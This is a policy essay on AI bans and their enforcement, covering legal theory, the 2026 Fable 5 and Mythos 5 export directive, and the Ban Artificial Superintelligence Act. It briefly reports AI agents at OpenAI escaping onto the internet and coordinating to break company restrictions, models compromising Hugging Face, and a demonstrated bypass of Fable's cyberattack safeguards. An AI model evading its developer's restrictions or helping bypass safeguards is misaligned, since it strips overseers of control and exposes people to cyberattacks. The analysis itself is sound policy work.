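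Delay could make a ban on training harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start by sharing information and then test ways of verifying what chips are doing before the full ban applies. In November 2025 they thought that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. The Dutch lost little by making their fireworks ban wait for an enforcement plan, because fireworks do not become much easier to make each year. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train an AI to a given ability falls to about a third each year, so an ability that took 10²⁴ operations in November 2025 takes about 3 × 10²³ now.

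## When the enforcement scheme is the whole policy

The substitution test keeps a ban fixed and swaps one enforcement scheme for another. One influential theory of law implies that this is impossible, because it treats a legal ban as nothing more than its enforcement.

### Kelsen, Hart and the Swiss voters

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), notes that law, morality and religion all forbid murder, but by different means. Morality requires people not to kill, while the law directs designated officials to use coercion against anyone who commits murder. For Kelsen, that instruction to officials is the real legal rule, and "do not kill" is at most a shorthand for it. On his view, the Dutch fireworks act is an instruction to police and prosecutors about what to do to people who let off rockets. Halving the fines would make it a different law, so it makes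 little sense to say that the ban is right and only the fines are wrong.

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, that treating all rules as directed only to officials distorts the way people talk about rules and use them. He compares it to the theory that the rules of a game are really directions to the umpire and the scorer. A footballer who keeps his hands off the ball is following a rule himself, even in the park, where there is no referee. In another chapter, *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, Hart adds that no society could support enough officials to tell each person separately what to do, so law has to work mainly through general directions.

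Hart also compares a fine with a tax. In both cases the law directs officials to collect money, but a driver who pays a €100 fine has done something the law forbids, while a driver who pays €100 in road tax has not. A theory that treats both laws only as instructions to collect money has trouble explaining the difference.

Hart seems right about most laws, but Kelsen's theory weakens the substitution test less than it appears to. Kelsen treats a law as an instruction to officials, with a condition (somebody lights an F2 firework) and a consequence (a prosecutor fines him). A voter can keep the condition and change the fine, the prosecutor or the way the police find out. Kelsen would call each version a new law, but the voter can still ask which is best and whether any is better than no law.

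Whether rules guide people who have little to fear from officials is partly a question of fact. Patricia Funk studied it in *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), using Swiss voting laws. In 1951 five cantons fined citizens who did not vote, usually one franc, then worth less than a dollar. Aargau, St Gallen, Thurgau and Zurich later abolished the duty and the fine, at different times, while Schaffhausen kept both. Funk compared turnout across the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, controlling for each canton's usual turnout, nationwide swings between elections, and differences in age, education, population and unemployment.

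In the working paper, Funk (2004) estimates that abolishing the duty to vote cut turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. The fall was 16 to 18 points in Aargau, 7 to 11 in St Gallen and 5 to 8 in Thurgau, while Zurich showed no clear change. Voters were probably not responding to the franc they saved, since postal voting, which several cantons introduced and which saved people a trip to the polls, had no clear effect on turnout.

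The evidence is thin, as Funk acknowledges, because it comes from only four changes in the law. Turnout in St Gallen had dropped sharply before the canton abolished the duty, so the drop may have led to the abolition, not the reverse. Aargau is the clearest case, and without it one of her two average estimates falls to about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Even a one-franc fine may have served as a yearly reminder of the duty. Eight other cantons had a duty to vote with no fine at all, and Funk left them out partly because their citizens might have forgotten that it existed. Her results therefore support only a modest version of Hart's view. A rule can affect behavior far more than its penalty would explain, but it may need some contact with officials to keep its effect.

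Most people already accept voting as a duty, and a ban on something profitable may work differently. *Law and Norms* (Lane and Nosenzo, 2019), which reports experiments with about 800 people in Britain and China, found that laws often, but not always, change what people consider acceptable. It also found some evidence that the effect is stronger when people are likely to break the law on purpose and officials can measure the violation accurately. Both are true of a very large training run in a declared data centre, so a ban on such runs might well persuade many engineers who never meet an inspector. But persuasion has limits, since about a fifth of Aargau's citizens didn't vote even while voting was compulsory.

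### Three conditions

Most bans therefore contain more than their enforcement, and critics and defenders can discuss the two separately. The separation fails, and criticism of the scheme becomes criticism of the policy, under any of these conditions:

1. The ban is defined by its proxy, so crossing a measured line is all that the law forbids.
2. One violator is enough to cause the harm.
3. There is no published standard, so the rule is whatever the enforcer decides.

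### Bans defined by a proxy

Many countries forbid dangerous driving and also set speed limits. If the limit on a road is 50 and a driver does 45 in thick fog, the police can still charge him with dangerous driving. The government can also change the limit without changing its mind about dangerous driving. But if the speed limit were the only rule, the driver in the fog would have done nothing illegal, and anyone who said the limit was set at the wrong speed would be criticising the whole law.

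A law that only banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations would be like the speed limit on its own. Suppose developers plan 50 runs in a year, ten of them above the line. Five of the 50 are dangerous, three above the line and two below it. Perfect inspectors would stop the three dangerous runs above the line, along with seven harmless ones. They could not stop the two below it, which would be legal, and the number of such runs would grow as training methods improved. To stop those runs, a defender of the ban would have to move the line or measure something else, and either change would create a new ban, as with Connecticut's contraceptives.

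Legislators can avoid the problem by forbidding dangerous models and using the line only to decide whom to inspect. A complaint about the line would then be a complaint about the enforcement scheme. But somebody would have to judge which models were dangerous, and if the law gave no standard for that judgement, it would avoid the first condition but meet the third.

### Bans that one violator can defeat

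A fireworks ban prevents most burns even if a tenth of the rockets in town still go off. But when a ban covers something that would let a single group kill millions of people, even one violation could be catastrophic. Suppose ten groups could each do it, and the enforcement scheme stops each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it stops all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If the scheme stops each group with probability 0.99, the probability of stopping all ten is about 0.90.

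| Groups that would try | Each stopped with probability 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

The formula for the value of a ban, *q*(*H* − *B*) − *C* − *D*, is misleading here because it assumes that stopping 95% of an activity prevents 95% of the harm. If one success causes all the harm, a scheme that stops each of ten groups with probability 0.95 gives up 95% of the benefit but avoids only about 60% of the expected harm, since that is the chance that all ten are stopped. With the fireworks town's figures of 100 for the harm, 40 for the benefit and 25 for the costs of the road checks, the formula gives 0.95 × 60 − 25 = +32, but the correct value is 60 − 38 − 25 = −3. If the scheme stops each group with probability 0.99, the value is about 90 − 40 − 25 = +25. On these numbers, a critic who shows that the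 inspectors stop 95% of violators, not the 99% their supporters promised, has shown that the ban is not worth having. The same discovery would lower the value of the fireworks ban only from about 34 to 32.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the groups depend on one another. If all ten buy chips from the same smuggler, catching him stops them all, and the probability of stopping all ten is closer to 0.95. The calculation also assumes that all ten would try. If the law persuaded eight of them not to, the scheme would have to stop only two, and the probability of stopping both would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Under these assumptions, persuading eight of the ten groups helps about as much as raising the chance of stopping each group from 0.95 to 0.99. The effect Funk looked for therefore matters more for such a ban, though the groups that a law cannot persuade may also be the hardest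 to catch.

Defenders can reply that a leaky ban still delays the first violation. If the figures above are annual, a ban with a 0.60 chance of stopping everybody lasts about two and a half years on average before somebody gets through, and one with a 0.90 chance lasts about ten. The chance that nobody gets through in the first five years is about 8% for the leakier ban and 60% for the tighter one.

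Those years are more valuable if people use them to reduce the harm, for example by repairing software flaws. Even if nobody does, a disaster in ten years is better than the same disaster tomorrow, because people get to live through the ten years. But the delay also postpones whatever good the technology would do.

A leaky ban can also change who succeeds first. Suppose that without a ban a careful company would succeed first, with a 0.1 chance of causing a disaster, and that the ban stops the company but not a secret project whose chance is 0.5. The ban then reduces the chance of disaster only if the extra years bring the project's chance below 0.1. The argument from delay is therefore good only if its defender can say who would evade the ban and what everyone else would do in the meantime, both of which depend on the enforcement scheme.

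### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A law might forbid "unsafe" models and leave an official to decide in private what that means. A company would learn what the law forbids only when the official forbids it. Another official might forbid something else, so replacing him would change the rule as well as its enforcement, and there would be no fixed rule for the substitution test. The United States came close to this in June 2026.

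Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

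Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

#### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

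The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

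Neither ground fits comfortably. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers but never the model itself. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently thinking that existing law did not cover it. The department could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. It also calls it odd to cite a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict nearly every foreigner in the world.

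Nationality was a poor proxy here. The order shut out a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but did nothing to stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreign spy, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out.

#### The reasons on each side

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not give the facts behind that risk. In Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, instead emphasised that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, and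 that Anthropic had refused. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic replied that the reported technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these tests, which Anthropic ran itself, are right, this is another form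 of the problem of the single violator, because the government had restricted only Anthropic's models and anyone who wanted those results could have used another company's.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that describes CAISI's view fairly, the order must have rested partly on something else. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) mentions concerns among reviewers at the National Security Agency.

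#### Exemption and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

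On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Baran reports that the company had promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing future models, and disclose malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

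#### What the government had banned

It is hard to argue that the government was right to impose this ban but imposed it badly, because it is hard to say which ban one would be defending. Lutnick's letter forbade foreigners to use two models. Sacks's account suggests a rule against offering a model after somebody has shown how to bypass its safeguards. The complaint about recklessness suggests a rule against refusing a government request.

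None of these rules explains everything the government did. A rule against foreign users would have kept out the foreign employees of approved organisations, but the government readmitted them on 26 June. A rule about bypassed safeguards would have applied to other developers, but Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. A rule against refusing requests would not obviously require a licence for each foreign user. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn, that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If so, the government changed its mind within three days, and nobody outside government could tell whether the facts or the standard had changed.

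In a letter on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick which criteria and evidence the department had used, whether other available models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A developer would need the same answers to obey the rule. Without them, the policy contained only Lutnick's decisions, so critics of those decisions were criticising the whole policy.

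The best defence of such an order is that governments sometimes have to act before anyone has written a rule, and that their evidence may be secret. This is a good reason for emergency powers and classified evidence, but it does not require a secret standard. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A standard that companies write for themselves deserves some suspicion. But under any published standard like this, Sacks and Anthropic would be arguing about a score, and independent testers could help settle the argument.

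With a published standard, it would also be possible again to judge the ban apart from its enforcement. The 90-minute deadline would be a fault in the scheme, as would most of the difficulty of checking nationality. R Street calls compliance "completely impossible", which was probably true that Friday evening. But banks check their customers' identities, and a company with several months could ask its users for documents. Under any scheme, an American could still forward answers to a foreigner, so that objection would count against the ban itself.

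### Shapira's defence of the precedent

Liron Shapira, who published the debate between Tegmark and Ball, welcomed the directive on a livestream four days after it arrived. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira says that the government acted "like a clown show", from bad motives, and without considering China or a treaty. He is happy anyway, because the order showed that a government can pause AI, and he thinks this precedent matters far more than the government's reasons. He would accept that the ban was unjustified, so he is defending only the example it set.

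Even a clumsy shutdown shows that officials can get a leading company to switch off its best models within hours, but it proves less than Shapira suggests. The order applied to the use of two models and did not stop anybody from training new ones. Other developers carried on, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the episode lasted 18 days. A pause on training would need inspectors to check that many companies and governments had stopped, whereas Lutnick needed only one company to obey a letter.

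The separation is much weaker as a claim about what is desirable, because how a government intervenes is part of the precedent it sets. Prakash Narayanan, a host of the livestream, agreed that technology companies had been deluded to think the government would never touch them. But he called the order "a little bit of a small tyranny" and thought such selective action would teach people in the industry to distrust the government.

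Later events partly support him. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports a similar request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary testing scheme. So far the precedent has mostly strengthened private requests from officials. Even that effect may not last, because one of Anthropic's customers has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its legal powers. If a court agrees, people will remember the episode partly as something the government had no legal power to do.

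Shapira's position would be stronger if a bad intervention made a good law more likely, and there is some evidence that it might. Rozenshtein responded to the order by calling on Congress to create a proper framework. Anthropic, which already accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. But Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, and legislators who remember the 90-minute deadline might decide that officials should not have this power at all.

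Shapira's happiness therefore depends on a forecast about Congress, and how Lutnick acted affects that forecast. Shapira seems to partly accept this, since he also told the hosts that it was probably time for a new administration. A new administration would change only who enforces the ban if the rule were published, but under a rule like Lutnick's it could change the ban itself.

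## Sorting the criticisms of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Lutnick's letter left Anthropic to guess what the government had forbidden. The most ambitious AI bill now before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), is far more explicit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It includes definitions, an enforcing body and penalties, so critics have had many provisions to object to, and a reader can check which of their objections redrafting would resolve.

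Congress is unlikely to pass the Act soon under a Republican majority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day before the sponsors introduced it, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would only encourage superintelligence, though he seems to have meant AI in general, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The fair comparison is therefore with schemes that a friendlier Congress might adopt.

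### The parts of the bill

The bill contains two bans, a pause and a licence requirement, as well as the means of enforcing them.

| Part | What it would do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Nobody may develop or deploy a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| Precursor traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six traits | Ban |
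| Advanced AI | Work stops on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules | Pause |
| Charters | Companies then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI | Licence requirement |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | It monitors the leading systems and supervises the removal of dangerous abilities | Enforcement scheme |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, and forced dissolution for companies | Enforcement scheme |
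| Foreign policy | The United States seeks agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere and uses export controls | Attempt to extend the ban |

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) takes the figure of 10²⁵ operations from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and ten times the limit in the draft international agreement. At the chip speed and price assumed for licensing, a run of that size would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, so the pause would affect companies beyond the richest few.

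The precursor traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, also lists the ability to get round restrictions, hack into computers, and "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

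### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors have already redrafted their definition of superintelligence once. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defined it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the first draft might have banned Astra.

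The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The objection that it would ban systems that merely equal people therefore no longer applies, whether or not Astra prompted the change.

The new wording doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat. Suppose officials test a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats a typical professional at 80 of them and the best specialist at 30. It is a superintelligence if the standard is the typical professional, but legal if the standard is the best specialist. The department could settle this by choosing one of these standards.

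Dean Ball raised a more basic objection in his debate with Tegmark. He expected a system that would surpass everyone at coding and legal reasoning without being dangerous. Conversely, a system could be superhuman only at hacking and virology and still help somebody kill millions. If general ability is such a poor guide to danger, counting the domains where a system surpasses humans will not identify the dangerous systems, however carefully anyone does it.

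The second half of the definition avoids this problem by naming the danger itself. But a developer cannot directly test whether a model could overthrow a government. An inspector has to infer this from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers, and the list of precursor traits is an attempt to specify which ones matter. The ban's aim is fairly clear, but enforcing it would depend on proxies.

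A simple test could help show whether the Act's definition is badly drafted or superintelligence is impossible to define. Somebody could write descriptions of 20 imaginary systems and ask people who want the ban to mark the ones it should cover. If the supporters mostly agree with one another but the bill's wording covers different systems, the wording is at fault and a better draft would fix it. If they disagree about half the list, they have no shared idea for a draft to express, and the criticism of the definition counts against the ban itself. The sponsors could then propose a different ban, on particular abilities.

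### Traits that current models already have

Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies develop today. He relies partly on the sponsors' announcement, in which Sanders and Casar attributed two of the listed traits to current models. They wrote that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers.

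He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People can dispute whether this amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

The other traits raise similar problems. Taken literally, the capacity to deceive humans covers a poker program that bluffs, and the capacity to modify its own functions covers a lot of software that nobody fears. Schlangen adds that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If a court treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, almost any improvement in AI might qualify as a precursor.

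A redraft could answer most of this. For example, Congress could forbid only systems that carry out AI research from start to finish without people, and could set the threshold for hacking ability above what current models can do. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, takes another approach in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would prohibit superintelligence in Britain but only monitor and restrict its precursors. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced it as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

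If Sanders and Casar copied the British approach, companies could keep their present models under supervision, and Schlangen's objection would largely disappear. But the regulator would have to notice when a precursor was about to become superintelligent and act in time, which takes more skill than enforcing a flat ban.

The sponsors may intend the bill to cover some current models. Casar said that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. If he wants to remove that ability from models already in use, Schlangen has described the bill's purpose correctly. The two would then disagree about whether such models are worth having, and redrafting the bill could not settle that. On a milder reading, a company might be able to keep a model once its engineers had removed the forbidden capability, since the department would supervise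 such removals. It is uncertain how often engineers could do that without damaging the rest of the model.

Schlangen also complains that the bill seems to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection applies to any ban on superintelligence, but it is weak. Laws against drunk driving and possessing biological weapons also apply before anybody is hurt, and waiting for harm makes little sense when the harm might be the end of human control.

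### Reckless engineers and dissolved companies

According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if she knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk. Before training a large model, nobody can be sure what it will be able to do. An engineer who starts a big training run therefore knows it may produce a forbidden trait, and if a jury thought the risk serious, she could go to prison for doing her ordinary job.

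The most obvious fix is for Congress to punish only people who know that their model has such a trait. This would leave the ban unchanged, but a company could then lower its legal risk by never testing its models. A third draft could require tests at fixed points during training, spare anyone who reports a trait and stops, and punish those who skip the tests or hide the results. The objection therefore applies to a particular enforcement scheme rather than to the ban itself.

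Graded penalties would also reduce the problems with forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes it as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently stops it from doing business. The threat is as severe as any fine, but a company that has broken the rule once, perhaps by accident, has nothing more to lose by continuing in secret. Its employees also have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the violation could put them and all their colleagues out of work. That is a serious drawback, since whistleblowers are one of the few means of finding violations that a government could use immediately.

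The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits someone who deliberately builds a system to overthrow a government, but it fits the engineer less well, because people who build nuclear weapons know what they are building and the engineer may not.

### A pause that depends on a department

Schlangen is sarcastic about the idea that saving humanity requires a new Cabinet department. A law's enforcer is often easy to replace, as it was with the Brady Act's gun checks, and an existing agency could presumably police a ban on superintelligence. The pause, however, depends on the new department, because it ends only when that department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

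The length of the pause therefore depends on who controls the department. A Congress that refused to fund it, or a president who left its senior posts empty, could prolong the pause for years without a vote on AI. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts with allies and have them issue lenient rules. Officials acting in good faith would also be slow, because of the months of review and public comment that Mark and Scher described.

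The sponsors could set an end date, or let the pause lapse once an existing office had published its rules and tests. Either change would alter how long developers had to stop, so it would change the ban as well as its enforcement. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The objections to licensing would then apply.

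The sponsors defend the pause partly by quoting the companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, notes that Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. This is a fair reply to any company that now calls a pause unthinkable. But the companies promised to stop only if safeguards failed, whereas the bill would stop every developer above the threshold, including one whose safeguards worked.

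### Lost benefits and disputed dangers

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the ban itself. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He would rather continue safety research and testing alongside development. This is a shared objection because the ban would forgo any such benefits even with lighter penalties or a different agency.

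However, the size of the loss depends on the definition. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. If the law stopped only superintelligence and new training runs above 10²⁵ operations, people could keep the models they have, and developers of smaller specialised systems could continue their work. If Schlangen is right about the precursor traits, people would lose the best models now in use, and Castro's complaint would be much stronger. The redraft that answers Schlangen would therefore also weaken Castro's objection.

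Castro adds that many of the worst dangers remain speculative. This criticism concerns how harmful superintelligence would be, so it would matter just as much if enforcement were perfect and free. Supporters reply by citing recent incidents. Sanders's Senate office describes one from July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI models under test also compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These cases are good evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their existing systems, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to disempower humanity, or would succeed.

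Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Their views deserve some weight because they know the work and might well lose money if it stopped. But they were describing the danger, so their endorsement is little evidence that the bill's definitions or penalties are well designed.

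Scholz also said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which describes a long pause better than a permanent ban. Someone could want a federal agency and accept a pause, yet think that Congress shouldn't permanently forbid a technology based on what people know in 2026. Conditions for lifting the ban, like the two in the Future of Life Institute's statement, would meet this objection. They would make little legal difference, because Congress can repeal any statute, but researchers would know what they had to establish before anyone lifted the ban.

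### Whether the United States should go first

Castro's other argument is that China will not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does. He concludes that the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage while doing nothing to eliminate the danger. A national ban might gain some time, about six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate, but no choice of definition, penalty or agency would make the delay last.

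An agreement with China would resolve the objection, and the bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek one, but the American ban would not depend on it. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason to prefer laws to voluntary commitments, but it does not address the objection about China.

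Sanders points instead to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan's example supports negotiating, but not giving something up first. The United States put new missiles into Europe in 1983 and removed them under the 1987 treaty, which required the Soviet Union to remove its own. Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme is a better precedent for the bill, because he acted before there was a convention banning such weapons. But biological weapons were of little military use, whereas Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

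Suppose, as rough values, that a ban which includes China is worth +50 to the United States, a ban without China is worth −10, and no ban is worth 0. Congress could pass a ban that applies at once or one that takes effect only when China accepts the same limits. If the conditional ban has a 0.2 chance of leading to an agreement, it is worth 0.2 × 50 = +10. The immediate ban is worth more than that only if its chance of leading to an agreement is above one in three, since 1/3 × 50 − 2/3 × 10 = +10. Supporters of going first therefore have to argue that it would make an agreement considerably more likely. China might be impressed by the sacrifice, or it might see no reason to accept limits in return for a ban that the United States had already adopted.

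Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, seems to prefer an agreement with China first. He said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Earlier in September he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

Castro's argument also depends on his view of the danger. If people can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains an enormous amount. If they can't, a Chinese lead would endanger China as well, and Beijing would have a reason to sign.

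### Four substitutions

Each criticism below faces four possible changes to the bill, one at a time.

| Criticism | Better definitions | Lighter penalties | Another agency | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor traits describe current models | Answered | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Nobody can define superintelligence | Disputed | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Penalties cover reckless conduct | Weaker | Answered | Survives | Survives |
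| The department controls the length of the pause | Survives | Survives | Weaker | Survives |
| People lose the benefits | Weaker | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The dangers are speculative | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| China will not stop | Survives | Survives | Survives | Answered |

The sponsors would have to make all the useful changes in the same bill. That bill might forbid both systems that could overthrow a government and AI research that runs without people, require tests, punish concealment most heavily, and take effect only when China agreed to the same limits. It would answer much of the published criticism, but some of the people who endorsed the original bill in September might not support it, because it would leave today's models on the market and might never take effect.

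### The "skinny bill"

Casar has since proposed something narrower. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans, according to Reason.

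Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a similar measure. His Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw self-improving AI until the federal government had safeguards in place, and violators could face criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary, so it is a pause in the sense used for the Future of Life Institute's statement.

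Casar's proposal states an aim but not a mechanism. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But Schlangen notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

A narrow bill would avoid several of the criticisms. People could keep the models they have, so they would lose only the benefits of faster progress. It might not create a new department whose staffing determined how long a pause lasted. Some of this advantage is temporary, because Casar has not yet proposed penalties that critics could object to.

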